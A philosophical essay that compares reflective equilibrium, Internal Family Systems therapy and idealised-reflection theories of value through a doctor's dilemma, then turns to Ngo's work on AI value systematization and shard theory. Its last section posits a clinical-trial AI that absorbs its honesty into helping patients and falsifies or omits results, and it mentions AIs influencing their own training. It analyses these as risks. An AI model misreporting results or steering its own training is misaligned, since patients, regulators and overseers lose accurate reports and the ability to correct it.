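Rawls and Internal Family Systems (IFS) differ most in how they treat fear. Rawls would set aside judgments a person makes when upset or frightened, while an IFS therapist looks for the frightened parts of the person.

Rawls has good reasons to filter out judgments made in these states, which he says are likely to be mistaken or to give too much attention to the person's own interests. Suppose a journal rejects the doctor's paper, and at two in the morning she judges that people who take Sundays off deserve to fail. By breakfast she doesn't believe this, and it would be odd to count her judgment as evidence about what people deserve.

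Peter Singer would probably filter out more judgments. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. In another, he can save them only by pushing a large man off a footbridge. A brain-imaging study found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer thinks people object to pushing because humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close range, and that this has no moral importance. A defender of reflective equilibrium can let in the judgment that pushing is wrong and then use Singer's argument as a reason to revise it, which makes the filter unnecessary.

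Edward (2022), in *Moral philosophy and problems of anxiety*, imagines someone who stays calm when one of her judgments conflicts with her moral system but becomes anxious when a second one does. If anxious judgments don't count, her system will never face more than one counterexample. The doctor might be like this. She can calmly admit that "time should go where it does the most good" gives the wrong answer about her father's birthday. But when she also thinks of a friend whose funeral she missed, she panics, so the filter excludes her judgment about the funeral.

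Edward's argument rests on an imagined person, so we can't tell how common this is. But it describes what an IFS therapist would expect a manager to do, and it means that the filter could exclude the cases that count most strongly against a theory.

The obvious remedy is to reconsider the funeral when she is calm. Edward replies that some people can't become calm about a subject and have nobody they trust to think about it for them, so they must either reflect while anxious or not reflect at all.

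Calm doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Filtering out fear would not remove biases like these.

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods' different purposes. A therapist has to hear a frightened part whether or not it is right, because it affects what the client does. A moral philosopher wants to know what is right, and fear is often a poor guide to that. IFS also limits the influence of fear. It lets frightened parts speak but expects calm from the person who listens and decides, whereas Rawls excludes the frightened judgment itself.

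For the doctor, the IFS arrangement seems better. She can write down what she thought when she panicked, including the funeral, and decide how much it should count once she is calm. She will then keep the funeral on her list of counterexamples and probably drop her verdict on people who take Sundays off. This doesn't help people who are never calm about a subject. It also assumes that calm is a fair state in which to decide, which is doubtful for drives such as the wish for greatness.

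### Can reasons change a drive?

A person who sees that a judgment rests on a mistake normally gives up the judgment. If someone accepted that aging differs from race in the way Daniels describes, but still argued against rationing by age on the grounds that the two are alike, we would suspect that she hadn't understood the argument. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls an attitude judgment-sensitive if a rational person would adopt it or give it up according to the reasons she sees. Belief is clearly judgment-sensitive, unlike hunger.

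Most drives are somewhere in between. The doctor's guilt responds somewhat to reasons, since it eases when she learns that her father doesn't feel forgotten. The recovering addict's craving hardly responds to them, even though he knows the reasons not to take heroin.

A drive can also change without anyone offering a reason, and this can be normal, though a similar change in a judgment can be suspect. Six months of Sundays with her father might make the doctor care less about the project, and that could be fine. But if those Sundays also convinced her that the project would help fewer patients, she would have good reason to distrust her new belief, since she had learned nothing about the project.

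Brandt proposed an alternative to reflective equilibrium called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. This is in some ways a compromise between integration and reflective equilibrium, because the facts are supposed to change the desires, but repetition gives the desires time to change. It doesn't help when two desires both survive and still conflict, as the doctor's might.

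Because drives respond slowly, the doctor could reach reflective equilibrium in an afternoon and still feel drawn to the lab for the next year. David Lewis thought that philosophers have reached no real equilibrium if their theories disagree with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". By that standard, reaching equilibrium sometimes takes integration as well as reflection. But Lewis was writing about opinions, and the addict doesn't think, even outside the philosophy room, that he should take heroin. His judgments can be in perfect equilibrium while his craving persists, and he has no reason to revise them to fit the craving.

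### More than one equilibrium

Suppose the doctor had started with one different judgment, that she should drive her father to his appointment even if a taxi would do. Her commitments would then support the two principles equally, and the model of Beisbart and colleagues would have two equally good results. In one, she accepts the principle that time goes where it does the most good, so she drops the apology and decides that her father can take the taxi. In the other, she accepts that family comes first, so she keeps the apology, stops believing that most Sundays should go to the project, and decides that even an urgent experiment can't displace a family lunch. The program chooses at random between tied options.

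Rawls left it open whether a unique equilibrium exists, and suggested that a person's starting judgments or the course of her reflection might affect where she ends up. He also allowed that one person may be torn between opposing conceptions of justice.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) studied the effect of the course of reflection. Their simulated agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. The doctor's cases might be Sundays that differ in five ways, including whether her father is ill and whether an experiment is urgent. Her rule would describe a typical Sunday for visiting him and how similar another Sunday has to be for her to visit. Even with five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, apart from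 the trivial ones in which she always visits or never does.

When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, change the typical case, change the limit or postpone the decision. A group of ten agents who started with different rules reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who shared a starting rule, the same intuitions and the same order of cases converged much more, but even they could reach different equilibria. More intuitions generally led to more divergence, because every conflict gave the agents another choice.

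Baumgaertner and Lassiter also wanted every agent to reach an equilibrium. Some agents might otherwise have reconsidered cases forever, so they removed an agent's intuition about a postponed case before the agent returned to it. In effect, they guaranteed equilibrium by suppressing intuitions. A therapist who promised that every client's drives would end up in agreement might have to do something similar.

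The simulations may exaggerate how much early choices matter, because their agents, unlike the doctor, can't reopen a case they have decided. Divergence also doesn't mean that all outcomes are equally good. Freivogel (2023) found in simulations that reflective equilibrium increased agreement without leading to a unique result, and concluded that more than one view may be justified, though not every view is.

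Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, each should look at where they diverged and ask whether the choices still seem right. The doctor could do this with her own past decisions. If she finds that a journal accepted her paper the same week she adopted her principle about doing the most good, she has a reason to reconsider the principle. This would work just as well in therapy, provided she had kept a record of how she reached each decision.

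### Conflicts that should perhaps remain

Value pluralists think that some conflicts between values shouldn't be resolved into a single system. Isaiah Berlin held that real goods can be incompatible, so choosing one means losing another, and even a better theory wouldn't prevent the loss.

Bernard Williams compared conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. A person who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is false gives it up and doesn't miss it, but a person who acts on one of two conflicting desires can still regret what she gave up. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to help at an accident may still owe an apology, because the promise still mattered even though helping mattered more.

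Under the model, the doctor had to drop an apology of this kind. If Williams is right, moral claims persist much as drives do, and a process in which we expect something to remain after a decision may guide moral reflection better than one that aims at a perfect match. Matthieu Queloz has recently taken up this pluralist tradition and questioned whether truths about values form a coherent system, as truths about the physical world seem to. If they don't, a weight of 0.55 on systematicity will sometimes lead people away from the truth.

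Pluralism can also be an excuse to stop thinking too early. The doctor could have declared that work and family are incompatible goods and never discovered that she had invented the deadline. People who thought equality ruled out rationing by age would have missed Daniels's argument if they had stopped there. Few people would want Huck to preserve the conflict between his friendship with Jim and his belief in slavery. So it makes sense to look for false beliefs and old fears first, and to treat a conflict as permanent only if it survives that search.

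Suppose the doctor has done all this and chooses her father over the project. Her drive towards research no longer resists the timetable, but she is sorry about the patients she might have helped. Reconciliation requires a drive to accept the policy, but the loss can still matter to her. A therapist who treated her sorrow as a burden to release would remove an accurate view of what she gave up.

The formal model has more trouble with such a case because it requires a theory to be consistent. The doctor can't keep both "time should go where it does the most good" and "family comes first". She could accept both if she weakened them to say only that doing good and being with family each count in favor of an action. But she could no longer use them to decide how to divide ten hours, and would have to use her judgment each week. Rawls might not have minded much, since he wanted to reduce people's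 reliance on intuition when principles conflict, but saw no reason to think they could do without it.

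## Can integration show what a person would want on ideal reflection?

Reflective equilibrium starts from the doctor's current judgments. Extrapolating her volition means trying to work out what she would decide after improvements she hasn't made and may never make. If therapy changes her in the same direction as those improvements, what she wants afterwards could be good evidence of what she would want on ideal reflection.

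In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. This is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. He meant this arrangement as a starting point, and the AI would first find out what people wanted to replace the arrangement with.

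### What each clause would change

Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond. Thinking faster lets a person find better means to their ends. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. The doctor might find a timetable that wastes less of her ten hours. Neither knowing more nor thinking faster requires her drives to change.

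For a person to become more like the person she wishes she were, her drives have to change, because she may wish that some of them were weaker or gone. Growing up farther together also changes her drives, but through her contact with other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

Another clause says that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included. So this clause determines which of a person's drives count, while the one about the people we wished we were changes the drives themselves. Both call for integration within one person.

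Besides muddle, or self-contradiction, Yudkowsky describes two other ways an extrapolation can be uncertain or hard to accept. One is spread, or unpredictability. A person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. In that case, her wish to be better would reduce the spread. But if she doesn't know what kind of person she wants to be, that doubt could affect thousands of later decisions and increase the spread.

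Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would let very distant selves warn people more easily than instruct them. For example, if our distant selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that gives us good reason not to let anyone destroy it all but little reason to fill our lives with it now.

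Integration reduces muddle, and under the 2004 proposal a less muddled person has more influence over everyone else. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The doctor, who is torn, would therefore count for less than a colleague who has never doubted that research comes first. She could gain influence by reconciling her drives, but also by suppressing her guilt so well that the extrapolation missed it. Yudkowsky decided almost at once that these rules might not belong in the starting point. But anyone who gives a wish more weight because the person seems undivided still faces this problem.

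### Who does the wishing?

On a Sunday evening the doctor wishes she were less driven, but after an experiment goes well she wishes she were less soft. Each wish probably comes from one of the conflicting drives, so an AI that made her more like the person she wished she were would strengthen whichever drive had produced the wish. If Byrnes is right about imagined approval, the wish would also depend on whom she had been trying to impress. In a mind like Wei Dai's toy model, the wish would be whatever the master had most recently installed.

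Yudkowsky discusses a related worry, that programmers might extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He argues that the programmers' idea that compassion is good and hatred is bad came from their own minds, so it is better to extrapolate people's ability to make that judgment than to build in one group's answer. He distinguishes what is human (what people are) from what is humane (what they wish they were). This is a good argument against letting programmers choose which drives survive, but one drive within a person could still choose for the others.

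Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred contains a better defense. Fred wants to stop hating because he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish to stop hating would grow stronger even after he learned that no such beings exist. That wish therefore deserves more trust than his decision to kill Steve, which rests on a false belief about his own motives and wouldn't survive better knowledge.

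The order of the steps matters. Yudkowsky argues that a person can ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more and had thought longer, and then let that slightly wiser self define it again. She can't define it by asking what she would call wise if she were wiser, because that is circular. Similarly, she could test a wish to be different against the facts before acting on it.

That works well for Fred but less well for the doctor, since both of her wishes could survive everything she learns. It might fail badly for Huck Finn, who thinks he is wicked because he can't bring himself to report Jim. If his wish to be a better boy came true too early in the extrapolation, he would lose his sympathy for Jim, and his later selves wouldn't miss it.

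Growing up farther together might correct the morals Huck learned from his town. Yudkowsky includes all of humankind, so Huck would grow up with Jim and other enslaved people as well as with the townspeople. A therapist in Huck's town could offer nothing like this, which gives extrapolation an advantage over therapy. But Yudkowsky also expects that some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, wouldn't be worth extrapolating, and Huck's neighbors would have said the same about Jim's conversation.

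### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's test for rational desires, from his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, is the closest philosophical precedent for using therapy to find out what someone would want on reflection. A desire is rational on this test if it survives repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Brandt calls this process "cognitive psychotherapy", but it isn't the kind of therapy that clinicians offer. He is mainly concerned with intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake.

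Under his theory, an adult's dislike of play would be faulty if she acquired it because her parents punished her for playing. If she kept reminding herself that nobody would punish her now, the dislike should fade. An IFS therapist might reach the same result by having her imagine visiting herself as the child who was punished.

Brandt allows much less into the process than IFS does. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt excludes the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He wanted only facts and logic to change a person's desires. This would protect the doctor from adopting her therapist's values out of admiration. But Sennett replies that many of the therapies Brandt relied on combine facts with relaxation, so their success doesn't show what facts can do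 alone. Brandt also allows repetition and vividness, which people don't normally need in order to believe something.

The method can count desires as rational even when they look irrational. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, knows exactly why, and still wants to drink. If no amount of vivid reflection weakens the desire, it counts as rational. Brandt accepted this kind of result and thought that some desires might resist reflection because people had learned them so firmly in childhood. The doctor's drive towards research might owe some of its strength to an exam she failed at eleven, but if reflection didn't weaken the drive, it would still be rational on Brandt's definition.

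The opposite failure is more troubling for the comparison with integration, because exposure can extinguish a desire without showing it to be mistaken. Suppose that every Saturday the doctor pictures in detail the smells and indignities of her father's old age, and by summer she no longer wants to visit him. Everything she pictured was true and relevant, but it made her squeamish without showing that she was wrong to want his company.

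Sennett explains why Brandt has trouble excluding such cases. Drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can also change desires, so the fact that a desire changes in response to information doesn't show that it depended on information. We can say that evidence changes beliefs in the proper way, while a drug only disrupts them. Brandt would need a similar argument about desires, and Sennett finds none.

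The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, any desire that survives is rational, no matter why it survives. On the second, its survival must reflect some merit it already had. The first reading makes the doctor's squeamishness decisive. The second avoids this, but then she needs some way to recognise that merit besides the test. The chapter also notes that Brandt's procedure already favors self-scrutiny and analysis over spontaneous self-expression, but considers this acceptable for the sake of rational discussion.

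LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition tries to deal with the problem by counting only valid arguments. This would exclude, for example, a rotating spiral pattern that hacks a person's brain. What counts as valid would depend partly on the distinctions people themselves would endorse. This easily rules out the spiral, but it is less clear whether the doctor's Saturdays, or six months of pleasant Sundays with her father, should count as valid arguments or be excluded like the spiral.

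### An adviser who has lived every life

Other philosophers replaced the repeated exposure with a single well-informed adviser. In Peter Railton's version, as Loeb (1995) quotes it, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are attractive because the adviser could apparently compare lives that an ordinary person can't, such as ten years devoted to the project and ten years close to her father.

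Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare the two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like to live. A written report might not be enough, because nobody learns from one what it is like to care for a dying parent. So perhaps she has to live both lives. But if she lives the scientist's life first, she takes its memories into the second, and remembering a great discovery changes what her years with her father are like.

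Perhaps she could forget the first life before starting the second, and recover all her memories at the end. Someone then has to compare the two lives, and it isn't clear what standards that person would use, since the scientist found long quiet afternoons unbearable and the daughter loved them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

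Rosati objects that people appreciate a life from a point of view, which depends on their character and on what they notice and care about. Someone who had fully taken up every point of view might have none of her own from which to compare them. If she did have one, the doctor could still reasonably ask why she should treat such a strange person's advice as authoritative.

These objections have little force when the adviser needs to know only slightly more than the person. If a friend asks for orange juice and you have only lemonade, it is usually safe to bring lemonade, as LessWrong suggests. More recently, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and economists are justified in relying on some versions of these theories, though it grants that serious conceptual and practical problems may remain.

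Integration avoids the impossible adviser because the doctor only has to become one slightly different person. But that means she never experiences the alternatives. After a year of therapy that brought her closer to her father, she can describe that year, but not what she would have thought after a year that brought her closer to her work.

### No neutral way to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. We can call someone an ideal judge of what time it is if her answers match the actual time, but on this view of value there is no independent answer to match. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, likewise says that people who hold such views normally think the idealised response makes something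 valuable, rather than just detecting that it is.

So something else has to pick out the right procedure, and Carlsmith considers three possibilities. The first is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, most naturally one that gives the person full information. But the doctor's drives can conflict even when neither rests on a mistake, so full information might not settle the conflict. The procedure could also include vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood, but we would need a reason to prefer these, and that reason would probably rest on a value judgment.

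The second possibility is to use the procedure she favors. This respects her, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about her Sundays. It also gives her views about how to reflect more authority than her other values. If a procedure she had endorsed led her to stop loving her father, she might sensibly take that as a reason to reject the procedure.

The third is to use the procedure she would favor if she were idealised, which is circular. Someone could break the circle by accepting any procedure that would be endorsed by the person it produces. Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment she came to understand what matters.

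Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancements. He still has to decide whether that change would be a case of learning something or of going wrong, and in his view the facts about what he would come to think don't settle that.

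One idealised version of the doctor is calm and reconciled, and another might be brilliant and restless. Therapy can show her what the calm version would want, but it can't show that she should follow that version rather than the other.

### Guilt first, or ambition first

Even a single procedure can give different results if its steps are taken in a different order. Suppose the doctor plans to work through her guilt about her father and her ambition for the project, one in the spring and the other in the autumn. This example ignores her wish for rest. Each drive starts with a strength of 6, in invented units. Of each drive's strength, two units come from false fears, which she will lose in either order. Another two come from her aims of enjoying her father's company and helping patients, which she will keep in either order.

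The last two units are harder to classify. Part of her guilt is a sense that she owes her father for raising her, and part of her ambition is a wish for people to remember her name. Each might be something she truly values, or left over from the evening when she was eleven and her father barely spoke to her.

If she begins with the guilt, she has no particular reason to distrust her sense of debt, so she keeps it. She and her father become close over the summer. When she turns to her ambition in the autumn, her wish to be remembered looks like a child's attempt to get his attention. She has his attention now, so she lets the wish go.

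If she begins with the ambition, she keeps her wish to be remembered. The work goes well, and by autumn she has colleagues who respect her. Her sense of debt now seems childish, like an attempt to please a man who had been cold to her, and she lets that go instead.

| | Guilt first | Ambition first |
|---|---|---|
| What she keeps in the spring | Her sense of owing her father | Her wish for people to remember her |
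| What she drops in the autumn | Her wish for people to remember her | Her sense of owing her father |
| Final strength of guilt and ambition | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Hours for her father, in proportion | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Hours for the project, in proportion | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

By the end of the year, the doctor knows the same facts in both cases. She might even learn in both that her father was silent that evening because he was frightened for her and didn't know what to say. In both she is calm and has no need to restrain herself, and in the spring each drive would have agreed to a process that fully considered both. Yet each version of her has eliminated a motive that the other still values, and thinks she has only got rid of a burden.

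The results differ because hearing the first drive changes the person who then hears the second. If the doctor alternated between them every week, she might keep both doubtful motives and give five hours to each side, but she would need a reason to think this third result more ideal than the other two. In practice, therapy usually starts with whatever the client came to complain about.

Yudkowsky would call this spread. He suggests that if one order of evaluation doesn't make humanity's wishes cohere, the AI could try one other order and should give up if that fails too, and he insists that it must never force an answer. These are sensible precautions against incoherence, but the doctor's values are coherent in either order, so a search that stopped at the first coherent result would keep the result of whichever order it tried first.

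### Will any acceptable result do?

Yudkowsky thought there might be several stable results, each best by its own standard. He responded "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. He pointed out that small accidents, such as a bird singing outside the programmers' window, will affect the distant future no matter what anyone does.

For the doctor, this is a reasonable attitude. Both versions of her love her father and do useful work, and it would be odd for either to regard her life as a failure because the other was possible. But a result that is acceptable to the person who reflects may not be equally acceptable to everyone it affects. Her father, who is eighty-four, gets twice as many hours in one case as in the other, and the patients have a stake in the result too.

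The reply also needs a standard for what is acceptable. If an outcome qualifies whenever the resulting person endorses it, a Huck who had forgotten Jim would qualify. Carlsmith suggests something more modest. Even if his possible idealised selves disagree about a great deal, none of the plausible ones would spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that doing either would be a mistake.

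The doctor can use her two imagined selves in this way. Both give at least three hours and twenty minutes each to her father and the project, so she has good reason to protect those six hours and forty minutes of the ten. The selves disagree only about the remaining three hours and twenty minutes. Yudkowsky wants his AI to leave options open where it can't predict what people will decide, and a therapist could do the same.

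Agreement between possible selves is weaker evidence when they share the same upbringing, as Huck's would.

### When there is nothing yet to discover

The doctor still has to do something with the disputed hours. Lukas Gloor, who has written about ethics without objective moral facts, thinks human values are underdefined in many places. On his view, there may be no fact about what she wants from those hours until she makes up her mind.

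Gloor builds on Sotala's picture of the mind as a set of subsystems that meet a person's needs. Some people also form what Gloor calls a life goal, an objective that a person comes to care about separately from the needs that led her to adopt it, and that becomes part of her identity. The doctor may have started research to win her father's attention. If she now wants the treatment to exist whether or not anyone learns that she worked on it, the project has become a life goal.

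He compares choosing a life goal with the much smaller choice between a weekend at home and a weekend of skiing. The person already knows that home would be warmer, but she has to decide whether comfort matters more to her than an active life. She tries out descriptions until one choice feels like her own. If she decides to ski, she may start to describe staying home as "lazy and boring" instead of "warm and cozy". Whether her wish to stay home was a weakness or a value depends partly on how she comes to see herself.

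If Gloor is right, integration helps create what the doctor would want, as well as revealing it. This would explain why the two orders of therapy gave different results without either being a mistake. Carlsmith similarly concludes that people can treat their idealised selves as advisers, but at some point have to choose for themselves rather than only try to match a standard.

Creating values in this way also makes suppression easier to miss. Gloor admits that people can redescribe their options to rationalise as well as to keep to their values under temptation. A doctor who made the project her life goal could start to describe every visit to her father as a distraction. She would feel wholly committed, and she would first give up the three hours and twenty minutes that both her imagined selves had protected.

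Someone might argue that she should put off any such commitment and trust a long process of reflection. If different ways of reflecting all lead to the same place, she would miss something important by deciding now, and if they don't, she loses nothing by waiting. Gloor rejects the claim that she loses nothing, because someone with firm convictions can lose something worth fighting for by deferring to a process whose result is partly arbitrary, though someone deeply unsure has less to lose. Carlsmith agrees that confidence is a reason for caution about how far to idealise oneself, but adds that even very uncertain people might prefer to be cautious.

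The doctor is unsure about only a third of her free time. She could reasonably let a year of therapy influence how she spends those hours and still decline any process that might end her love for her father, no matter how happy it would make her.

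## Would a reflective AI let one value absorb the others?

The doctor can refuse to start a process that might end her love for her father. If she starts one by mistake, it will take months, and she can stop it partway. An AI that could examine and rewrite its own values might complete a similar change before anyone noticed. Whether it would make such a change depends on what happens when a mind tries to make its values fit together. The arguments about this are still mostly theoretical.

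Suppose an AI runs the clinical trial that grows out of the doctor's project. Training has given it the desire to report results honestly, help patients, and finish the trial. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when a few awkward results could delay a treatment that the AI expects to save lives.

### Systematization and conservatism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes how one of these values might take over. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines systematization as the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Something similar happens to beliefs in science, as when Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so Ngo thinks an agent balances simplicity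 against conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals.

His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie is useful. The trial AI could change in the same way. "Help patients" is a simple value that seems to cover the other two, since false reports usually harm patients and the trial exists to help them. An AI that kept only this value would still report honestly almost all the time, but it would leave out the awkward results if it calculated that patients would gain.

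If the AI absorbs honesty into helping patients, honesty no longer has any influence in the cases where the two used to conflict, which are the only cases that could show whether the AI cares about honesty. The result could easily be mistaken for reconciliation, because the conflict is over and honesty still has a place in the new system.

An agent can also lose a value because it doesn't fit with the others. Ngo points out that if an agent systematizes all but one of its values, the last will look disproportionately complicated, and dropping it will make the whole set much simpler. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the doctor lost her belief that she owed her father an apology in much the same way.

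Ngo doesn't think simplicity must prevail over conservatism. People seldom try to systematize their taste in food, and he thinks those who become utilitarians care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so have a greater need for simple values. Training encourages both conservatism and simplicity. It changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve what the network already has, but it also favors simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency because it helps a model handle new tasks. Ngo acknowledges that the theory is very speculative.

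### Why would a mind do this to itself?

A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that any mind would choose to systematize its values. A mind that values three things and finds a fourth that sums them up has learned a useful shortcut, but it has no reason to start caring about the fourth instead. It could use the shortcut when pressed for time and check the results against the original three.

Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check anything against. For example, the trial AI may have no settled view on whether omitting a reading from a faulty instrument is dishonest. A broader principle would settle the matter, and he thinks a capable mind will look for parts of its thinking that don't make sense and correct them.

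This is a good reason to make values more precise, but a weaker reason to merge them. Another commenter suggested that a mind could just add special cases, as chess experts do when they refine their rules and learn the exceptions. The trial AI could decide that it may omit a faulty reading if it says so in the report. Honesty would then be clearer but still a separate value. An AI with plenty of memory can store many such exceptions, which fits Ngo's view that it needs simplicity less than people do.

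The first commenter did see a reason to delete some values. In their example, a psychopath loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The killing would always lose him more money and power than the thrill was worth, so he might as well train himself out of the urge. He would then make the same choices without having to consider it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength of the trial AI's concern for honesty has never exceeded 4, and that the other two values have totaled at least 5 whenever they opposed it. Deleting the concern would have changed none of the AI's past decisions. But next year the AI might face a much worse lie, one that would have raised the concern to 9. The commenter's argument holds only for a value that would lose in every possible situation. For a value that would sometimes win, he suggested that an agent could keep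 a version that switches on only when the stakes are high. An AI that judged only from its past cases would delete too much. People are partly protected from this mistake because they can't delete a drive at will.

### Ngo's coalition

Conservatism can't mean keeping every value as it is. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on elaborate hypotheticals in which God existed.

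Ngo therefore expects some systematization and some conservatism, and he models the balance between them as a bargain. The model depends on three assumptions, and he raises an objection to each.

1. An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. Researchers still dispute whether whole AIs have this kind of awareness, so it is even more speculative to attribute it to their parts. Ngo finds it plausible for large subagents, such as a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones.
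2. The agent also has a goal of systematizing its goals, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they all develop. The objection is that training may change an AI's values whatever its goals have agreed. Ngo replies that AIs will probably gain ways to influence their training, for example by producing the data or by persuading people to change the procedure.
3. Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behavior, but they affect how strong each goal's position is and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Here the difficulty is that nothing obvious would make an agreement binding.

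In this model, Ngo thinks a mind would end up with extremely simple values only if its goal of systematizing had unlimited bargaining power. An example is the "squiggle-maximizer" that AI safety researchers sometimes imagine, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular pattern. In other minds, the result would depend heavily on the starting values, and an unsophisticated goal could keep some influence that it had secured early. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does.

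### What would make an agreement binding?

Suppose the trial AI's values reach an agreement. Its concern for honesty will no longer slow the trial with endless checks, and in return the AI will never falsify a result. A year later the AI is far more capable, and it sees that one falsified result would save many patients. Its earlier version wasn't capable enough to predict whether the later one would keep the agreement, so it couldn't have made agreeing conditional on that prediction.

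Ngo tentatively answers with an argument from symmetry. If the AI breaks the commitments of its past self, nothing stops its future self from breaking the commitments it makes now. He also thinks that a more capable self can usually spare the resources to grant its past selves' wishes, because it has more than they had.

The argument works best when keeping a commitment requires little sacrifice. But honesty most needs protection when a lie would save many patients, and keeping the agreement then means not saving them. The argument also assumes that the AI will need its future self's loyalty. An AI that could break one last promise and then make its values permanent would have little to fear from its successors. Ngo himself warns against wishful thinking here, and a central aim of his research is to find a stable reason to keep such commitments.

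By 2025, Ngo relied less on promises and more on procedures that every subagent does best by following. The standard example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. He suggests that a mind could use something like a prediction market to form its beliefs, an auction to choose its actions, and a vote to settle its values. For the vote, he favors a random ballot, in which each subagent's favorite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

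Suppose the trial AI's concern for honesty has 30 percent of the votes, its concern for patients 45 percent, and its wish to finish the trial 25 percent. Only the concern for honesty favors reporting the awkward results. Under a random ballot, the AI reports them 30 percent of the time. Every value keeps some influence, but nobody would call an AI honest if it falsified its reports 70 percent of the time. The concerns for honesty and for patients could do better by moving their votes to a compromise, such as reporting everything and asking the regulator for a fast review, which would then win 75 percent of the time. One drawback, Ngo notes, is that subagents have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

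Another procedure on his list suits honesty better. Each subagent could have sole control of one kind of decision, so that the subagent concerned with honesty would decide what goes into reports and the one concerned with patients would decide on treatment. Some decisions would involve both. Removing a very sick patient from the trial, for example, is a treatment decision that also changes the reported results.

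One critic objected that subagents would do better to merge into an agent with a single utility function. Ngo replied that a married couple might, in theory, coordinate best if one partner made every decision and gave full weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to this, because that partner would then have no reason to keep considering the other's interests. He thinks subagents will accept some inefficiency to avoid the same risk.

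Another reader suggested that a coalition could choose a leader at random and stop being a coalition. Ngo agreed that coalitions are unstable in this way, just as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but he thought that those countries tend to be overtaken by countries that avoid it. This argument applies only to minds that have rivals, so an AI without serious competitors could let one value dominate for a very long time.

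### Shards and the values handshake

Supporters of shard theory describe learned values in a less orderly way. A shard is an influence on decisions that training has strengthened and that is active only in some situations. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner imagines an AI that is rewarded near diamonds. It develops a strong shard for acquiring diamonds and others for seeing them and being near them. It also develops shards for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval.

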